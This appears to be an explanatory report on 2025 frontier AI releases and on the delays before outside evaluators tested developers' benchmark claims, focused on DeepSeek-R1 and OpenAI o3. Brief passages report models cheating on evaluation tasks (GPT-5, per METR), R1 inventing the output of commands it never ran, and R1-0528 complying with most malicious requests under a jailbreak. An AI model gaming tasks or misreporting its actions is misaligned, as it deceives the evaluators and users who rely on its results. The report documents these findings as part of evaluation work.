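# Frontier AI models released in 2025 and how quickly outsiders tested their capability claims

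## The 2025 releases and what counts as an independent test

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released models in or near that class. A capability claim is a developer's public statement of what its model can do. Most of the 2025 releases came with self-reported scores, which are test scores that the developer both measured and published. Outsiders then ran their own tests, some publishing on release day and others months later, and their figures did not always match the developer's.

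Eight of the year's 22 main releases were open-weight, so anyone with the hardware could download the model's parameters and run it. The other 14 ran only on servers that the developer or its cloud partners controlled, so outsiders needed a customer account or the developer's help to test them.

| Public availability, 2025 | Developer | Model | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes |
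| 17 February | xAI | Grok 3 | No |
| 24 February | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No |
| 27 February | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | No |
| 25 March | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| 5 April | Meta | Llama 4 | Yes |
| 16 April | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | No |
| 28 April | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Yes |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No |
| 9 July | xAI | Grok 4 | No |
| 11 July | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | Yes |
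| 5 August | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | No |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 | No |
| 21 August | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No |
| 6 November | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| 19 November | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | No |
| 24 November | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | No |
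| 1 December | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes |
| 11 December | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | No |

None of these models is still at the frontier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the capabilities index kept by the research institute Epoch AI.

### What goes into a score

A capability claim usually rests on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model solves one when its code passes automated tests.

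Scoring methods can produce odd results. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the answer is in the required format. Under that rule, Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Some other benchmarks use a second AI model to grade answers or play a customer, and the choice of that model can change the score.

The wording of the question also varies. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that four common programs for running GPQA Diamond use four different prompts, and that their default "temperature", which controls the randomness of a model's output, ranges from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss and got averages between 74% and 80%. That spread means little on a test of only 198 questions, because a single run has a standard error of about three percentage points if the model's true accuracy is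 77%.

The developer also decides which version of the model to test. One product name can cover several sizes, a raw model and a chat model, and several levels of reasoning effort. Reasoning effort is a form of test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer. Another form is running the model on a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. An outsider can get such settings wrong without noticing. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss through a reseller, one cloud provider did not receive the effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

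The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and repeated turns, matters most in tests where the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Developers also change the test set-up between their own releases. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It seems to have kept this set-up for Opus 4.5, averaging over five trials, and then turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6. Increases in Anthropic's scores therefore reflect both better models and changes to the test. OpenAI ran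 only 477 of the 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

The test machine's memory can also affect a model's score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource limits after seeing that a brief spike in memory use can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

These choices add up. In a hypothetical example, a developer and an outside tester each run the same model on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, 20 of which have broken test environments.

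- The outsider uses a plain scaffold, allows one attempt per task and counts the 20 broken tasks as failures. The model solves 312 of 500, or 62.4%.
- Leave out the broken tasks and the same 312 successes become 312 of 480, or 65%.
- With the developer's own scaffold, the model solves 348 of the 480, or 72.5%.
- With five attempts per task and a program that picks the most promising one, it solves 384, or 80%.

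The developer announces 80% and the outside tester publishes 62.4% for a model with the same parameters, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. From these two figures alone, a reader cannot tell whether the developer exaggerated or the tester failed to get the model to perform as well as it can.

The causes of real gaps are often hard to separate in this way because developers leave out the details. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, since testers often do not report their prompt and temperature. In a later essay, however, it found that developers' scores on this benchmark match independent runs. Agent tests involve far more choices, so their results can differ in more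 ways.

### Who the outside testers are

An independent evaluator is any body other than a model's developer that tests the model. This is a weak condition, because the evaluator may still depend on the developer for access, money or permission to publish. The degree of dependence varies with the kind of tester.

Benchmark owners maintain a set of tasks and run new models on it. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation does it with the ARC-AGI puzzles. They mostly see what a customer sees, which is the text that goes in and comes out. Their strength is that they keep some test questions unpublished so that no developer can train on them. This guards against contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Epoch AI funds its benchmarking mainly through philanthropic grants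 and donations, plus some dedicated grants and commissioned work for particular projects. Donors also support the ARC Prize Foundation.

LMArena, the best-known public voting site, ranks models by having visitors compare their answers. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site collects a great many real questions and preferences, but people can prefer an answer that is wrong. It grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and raised money from venture investors in 2025. Developers can enter models under code names before release, so a ranking may describe a version that the public never receives.

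Risk evaluators look for abilities that could make a model dangerous. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own, and Apollo Research in London tests for deception and hidden aims. These groups sometimes see much more than a customer does. For GPT-5, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a review of the model's reasoning that revealed many cases of cheating on tasks. It also describes OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

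METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts model access and free usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports dated 2025. Six were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team, whose weights anyone could download. METR's formal reports on closed models that year therefore covered only companies that had agreed to take part.

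Evaluators with close access to a developer may not be able to publish all their evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its broad conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Readers of such a report have to take more on trust than readers of a benchmark score with public logs, even though the evaluator knew more.

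Government institutes test models with public money. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for misuse in biology, chemistry and hacking, among other things, and can draw on national security expertise that private groups lack. Companies voluntarily give it some models before release. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The UK institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the science is too young for tests to certify that a model is safe, and presents outside testing as a way to check companies' claims and encourage better practice.

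Evaluators can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but few run the largest ones on their own machines. They rent access from hosting companies instead, and Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests under load. These problems were worse with new models than with established ones. Evaluators could check a host's results against the developer's own service, but they may not want to send private questions there. Epoch AI says this trial and error with hosts is one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long.

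### Four dates and the testing delay

How quickly outsiders tested a model depends on which dates one compares. Four are easy to mix up:

- **Announcement:** the developer publishes its claim.
- **Public availability:** people outside the company and its chosen testers can use the model.
- **First independent result:** an outsider publishes a test of anything under that model's name.
- **First matching result:** an outsider publishes a test of the same version and the same capability that the claim was about.

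The testing delay is the number of days from public availability to the first matching result. Suppose a company announces a model on 1 March with a high programming score and opens it to the public on 20 March. On 22 March a voting site ranks a chat version tuned for friendliness. On 19 April an evaluator publishes a programming score for the version on sale. The testing delay for programming is 30 days. Counting from the announcement would give 49 days, and counting from public availability to the voting site's ranking would give two.

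Both errors have examples among the 2025 releases. OpenAI announced scores for o3 four months before releasing the model, and Meta advertised a leaderboard score for Llama 4 that came from a version it did not release to the public.

A model can also have several delays, one for each capability, and a short delay for one is not evidence of short delays for the others. Many of the delays are uncertain by a day. For instance, METR's report on DeepSeek-R1 is dated 5 March, but METR's log of measurements gives 6 March.

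A delay of zero is possible only if outside testers can use the model before its release, because testing takes too long otherwise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes using a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, then making six runs at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people must check suspicious successes for cheating, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. The AI Security Institute gives a similar figure for its lightest, automated tier of testing, including quality checks and reporting. In its deepest tier, which can include experts probing the model and studies with human subjects, the tests alone can take several weeks.

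### METR's 50% time horizon

Most benchmark scores are percentages that cannot be compared across benchmarks, so METR describes a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips took eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, timed them, and set each task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.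 If three people need 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that lacked good human times.

The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

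Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted to the data. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

If a hypothetical model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.7, with logarithms to base 2, each doubling of task length subtracts 0.7 from the quantity inside σ. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than 60 minutes, so the model's chance of success is σ(1.4), or about 80%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.4), or about 20%. For an eight-hour task, it is about 11%. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore around 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

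The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time they take people. It does not measure how long a model can run unattended, and METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A time horizon therefore cannot confirm or refute a developer's claim that its model worked for many hours without help.

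A model's chance of success varies from task to task, even among tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's human baseline times came from professionals who had little background on each task, like new hires. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

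The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have since questioned the shape of the curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyses METR's later set of 228 tasks. For 29% of these tasks, an expert estimated the time because there were no usable human timings. When Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary with human time more flexibly than METR's formula allows, they found that it barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much less of an achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The finding mostly affects models older than the leading ones of 2025. METR itself warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public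 models' abilities relevant to AI research have since become harder to measure.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They trusted this rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all models' horizons in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports their view. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual variation between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A published horizon of two hours could then mean anything from about 50 minutes to more than four and a half hours. Comparing two models on the same tasks is therefore safer than treating either horizon as a literal length of work.

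## DeepSeek-R1: an open model that markets judged before evaluators did

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. To make it, DeepSeek further trained its December 2024 model, DeepSeek-V3, by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek (2025) announced "performance on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model OpenAI had released in full the month before. The licence let anyone download, modify and sell the model, so outsiders could start testing it that day.

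The claim rested mostly on mathematics, programming and science questions. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these scores:

- 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students
- 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems
- 71.5% on GPQA Diamond
- 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified
- a rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces above that of 96.3% of human contestants

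OpenAI had reported 79.2% for o1 on AIME 2024 and 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so by their developers' own measurements, R1 and o1 were level on both tests. DeepSeek's paper also lists weaknesses. R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and it was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because tests of that work ran too slowly for large-scale training.

R1 was also cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*.

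### What the $5.6 million covered

News reports about R1 often quoted a training cost of less than $6 million, a figure that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for V3. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

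The figure is therefore the rental value of the chips during V3's final training. It leaves out earlier research and trial runs, salaries, data and the purchase of the company's 2,048-chip cluster. It also leaves out the later training that turned V3 into R1.

The number of chip hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the size of V3 and its training data that training took about 2.5 million hours. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes as comparable to V3 or worse. By that comparison, DeepSeek was about 11 times as efficient, though the same paper notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's figures. Neither calculation shows DeepSeek's total spending, so it was a mistake to compare the $5.6 million with an American company's whole research budget.

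### A week to the market's verdict

On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that if so little computing could produce a model as good as o1, AI companies would need fewer chips. Their evidence was DeepSeek's scores, the V3 cost figure and people's first impressions of the model. METR published its report on R1 37 days after the shares fell.

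| Date, 2025 | Days after R1's release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 0 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 27 January | 7 | Nvidia's shares fall about 17% |
| 29 January | 9 | The ARC Prize Foundation publishes one of the first outside scores, with R1 below o1 on its puzzles |
| 5 March | 44 | METR reports on R1 |
| 27 June | 158 | METR reports on six DeepSeek and Qwen models |
| 30 September | 253 | CAISI reports on R1 and two later DeepSeek models |

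The R1 name also caused some confusion. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six much smaller "R1-Distill" models. Other companies had designed these models, and DeepSeek had trained them on R1's output. IBM's *DeepSeek* warns that they are fundamentally different from R1 despite the name.

### METR's tests

METR tested V3 before it tested R1. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) came out on 12 February, 48 days after V3's release, and rated the model on par with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

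METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) tested R1 on 76 tasks in cybersecurity, AI research and general software work. Most of the tasks take people between five minutes and eight hours. METR rented access to the model from a hosting company. R1's 50% time horizon was 35 minutes, which was slightly better than o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, and much worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

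R1 also did little better than V3, whose horizon was just under 33 minutes. METR found this striking because DeepSeek had reported a gain of 30 percentage points over V3 on LiveCodeBench, a test of self-contained programming problems. But DeepSeek reported a gain of only seven points on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to work inside an existing project. METR's tasks also take many steps, and R1 made basic mistakes on them. It sometimes invented the output of a command it had not run, or issued several commands when told to issue one. It often could not fix its own failing code.

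A second set of tests used six problems in AI research, such as making a machine-learning program run faster. Given 16 hours per problem, R1 performed at the 28th percentile of human experts, and only about as well as o1 did in one hour.

METR's results show that R1's parity with o1 on mathematics and science tests did not carry over to long tasks with tools. METR did not rerun those tests, so its results do not contradict DeepSeek's scores. The 44-day delay applies only to long software tasks, which DeepSeek's announcement hardly mentioned. METR also cautioned that it had spent less than a week adapting its scaffold to R1. That work had noticeably improved the results, and more might have improved them further.

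In June METR published a comparison of four DeepSeek models and two from Alibaba's Qwen team, using 131 tasks with eight runs per task. The table also includes two OpenAI models that METR had tested earlier.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 minutes | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | 2–11 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18–82 |
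| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | 9–35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | 14–51 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 minutes | 11–42 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 46–169 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 13–64 |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable on these tasks as the best models of late 2024. Its estimate of R1's time horizon had fallen from 35 minutes in March to 27 because METR had changed the set of tasks, while the model stayed the same. The best estimate puts R1 behind o1, but the intervals overlap so much that the two could be equal. METR also spent only about one working day adapting its scaffold to each model, less than it had for some earlier ones, so part of the gap may reflect this limited adaptation.

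### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported on three DeepSeek models on 30 September: R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. By then R1 was 253 days old and V3.1 was 40. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The 19 included private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

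The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. CAISI reported that it solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cybersecurity. Scores that CAISI published in December, in a report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, suggest that this is a relative figure. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a difference of about 12 percentage points, or 22% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%, so GPT-5 solved 84% more. V3.1 nearly matched Opus 4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, scoring 89% to Opus 4's 90% or so.

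CAISI also found that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the model was GPT-5-mini. The January comparison was between the per-token prices of R1 and o1. CAISI compared newer models and accounted for how well they did the work, so both comparisons can be right.

The CAISI evaluation also did not test DeepSeek's January claim that R1 matched o1. It left out o1, and every US model it included was newer than R1. Opus 4 came out four months after R1, and GPT-5 more than six. CAISI measured how DeepSeek's models compared with the best American ones in September 2025, and R1 could have trailed GPT-5 by a wide margin even if it had matched o1 in January.

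CAISI's GPQA score for R1 was close to the one DeepSeek reported in January, but on SWE-bench Verified CAISI measured 25.4%, compared with DeepSeek's 49.2%. CAISI has since noted that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and compute limits. R1's trouble with tools may have widened the gap, since CAISI ran the model as an agent. R1-0528 solved 44.6% in the same test, so DeepSeek had fixed much of the problem within four months.

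The remaining tests covered security and censorship. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

### The argument over the report

President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Department presented the results as a national victory. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said the report confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

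In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's report a political "hit piece". Hartford, who makes open models without safety restrictions, objected that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks and that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. Hartford also accused CAISI of conflating the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers with the risk of running a downloaded copy, which sends nothing to DeepSeek.

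The complaint about open models overlooks gpt-oss, an open-weight American model that CAISI tested. V3.1 beat it on SWE-bench Verified, 54.8% to 42.6%, but lost to it on both hacking benchmarks. A summary comparing those two models would have been much more favorable to DeepSeek than one comparing V3.1 with the best US model on each test. Hartford is right that outsiders can't check the private benchmarks, but keeping them private also guards against contamination. The political language is a reason to read the summary carefully, but it doesn't make the scores wrong.

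### DeepSeek V4 in 2026

CAISI's next DeepSeek report came much sooner. It tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, at most a month after testing began. This time it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning developers could not have trained on the questions. One was the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language.

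| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 was close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests and far behind on the held-out ones. This pattern could come from contamination or from V4 being better at the kinds of problems in popular benchmarks, and CAISI's results do not distinguish between the two.

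To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time horizon. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten.

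CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind the frontier because V4 performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months, since they placed V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI got worse results for V4 mainly on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, so the choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. The cost comparison now favoured DeepSeek, as V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US match, on five of seven benchmarks.

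DeepSeek has also commissioned an outside test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, covers the safety of a later version of V4. DeepSeek paid for the work but did not review, revise or veto the findings.

### What open weights did not solve

METR and CAISI could test R1 without DeepSeek's permission, but the work took time, money and skill. METR discarded about 3% of its main runs in March because the hosting service was unstable. CAISI avoids such services by downloading the weights of Chinese models and running them on its own cloud servers, which requires expensive chips and people who can set them up correctly.

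Even with practice, testing a model takes weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, is dated 22 days after the model's release, though it quotes a share valuation from nine days after that date. The right settings matter as much as the hardware. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a special prompt from the developer, Z.ai, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

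## OpenAI o3: scores announced four months before the model was released

OpenAI presented o3, its successor to o1, in a livestream on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. At first it gave access only to safety testers, as the programmer Willison recorded in live notes on the presentation. Other outsiders had to wait for the release to test o3, whereas they could test DeepSeek-R1 on the day DeepSeek published its scores.

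In the results announced in December, o3 scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. It solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, compared with 2% for earlier models, and scored 76% and 88% in two runs on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

Outsiders tested o3 quickly after its release. Epoch AI published its FrontierMath result on 18 April, two days after the release, and ARC Prize published its puzzle results on 22 April, six days after. These dates were 119 and 123 days after the December presentation. Both scores were much lower than the ones people had been quoting since December. METR had tested o3 on other tasks before the release.

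### ARC-AGI-1 before and after the release

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy, but GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, scored only 5%.

The ARC Prize foundation, not OpenAI, measured o3's scores on this test. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), describes running the model on 100 puzzles that the foundation keeps off the internet, at two levels of computing that OpenAI chose. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, which took about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. At the price OpenAI later set for o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3, the first run would have cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560. ARC Prize had paid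 people roughly $5 per puzzle.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. The 100 test puzzles were different, but practice on the format may have helped. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without that training for comparison.

The o3 that customers received in April was a different model from the one OpenAI announced in December. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed this and described several changes. The released o3 could take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products but had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles. It also had less test-time compute than the December version, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview.

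| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | High effort | No valid score |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |

At medium effort, o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, its score would have been 60%, well short of the preview's cheaper run. o3 was still the best publicly available model ARC Prize had tested. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, it scored below 3% at both settings.

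These results show that ARC Prize's December scores, though independent, were for a version of o3 that nobody could buy. OpenAI changed the model, the training data and the computing power together, so the results don't show how much each change lowered the scores.

### The unfinished high-effort runs

ARC Prize tried to test the released o3 at its highest effort setting, which would have been the natural comparison with the preview, but most of the requests failed or timed out. o3 answered 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right.

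ARC Prize kept this score off its leaderboard because the 37 puzzles o3 answered were not a random sample. Early answers were right more often than late ones, and the puzzles with no answer tended to be ones that models failed at lower effort settings. o3 was in effect scored mostly on the easier puzzles, so its score is not directly comparable with the preview's 87.5%, although the two look close.

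The size of the bias depends on how o3 would have done on the 63 missing puzzles. If it would have solved a share m of them, its score on the full test would be:

score = 0.37 × 0.82 + 0.63 × m

The first term is about 0.30, so the 37 returned puzzles contribute 30 points and the rest depends on m.

- If o3 would have failed every missing puzzle, m is 0 and the score is 30%, lower than at low effort.
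- If it would have solved 37% of them, the score is about 53%, the same as at medium effort.
- To equal the preview's cheaper run at 75.7%, it would have needed to solve 72% of them.
- To equal the preview's 87.5%, it would have needed 91%.

In the last case, o3 would have had to do better on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones, where it got 82%. So the released model at high effort almost certainly scored below the preview's best score, and probably below 75.7% too.

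Results for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, show how misleading such partial scores can be. At high effort, o4-mini returned answers to only 29 puzzles and got 89% of them right, which would put it ahead of both o3 and the preview. At medium effort, it returned far more answers and scored about 42%, compared with o3's 53%.

### FrontierMath: 25% or 10%

FrontierMath problems are much harder for people. A typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula, so a computer can grade it.

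OpenAI's December figure was 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On the livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that o3 had scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. According to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. Chen had announced the higher score, and people remembered that one.

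The same thing happened with o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool, including more than 28% of the hardest tier. It described these numbers as provisional, and its chart showed results without tools. In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini at high effort scored 11%.

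| Model | OpenAI's higher score | Epoch AI's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25% | About 10% | 2.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 32% | 11% | 2.9 |

On a test of 290 problems, a score of 10% has a standard error of nearly two points, so Epoch AI's scores for the two models are practically equal. OpenAI's scores are between two and a half and three times as high for both models. The similar ratios suggest a common cause, which is a reason to look first at how OpenAI ran the test.

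### Why OpenAI's scores were higher

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only guess why the scores differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. Another possible reason is that the o3 model changed between December and April.

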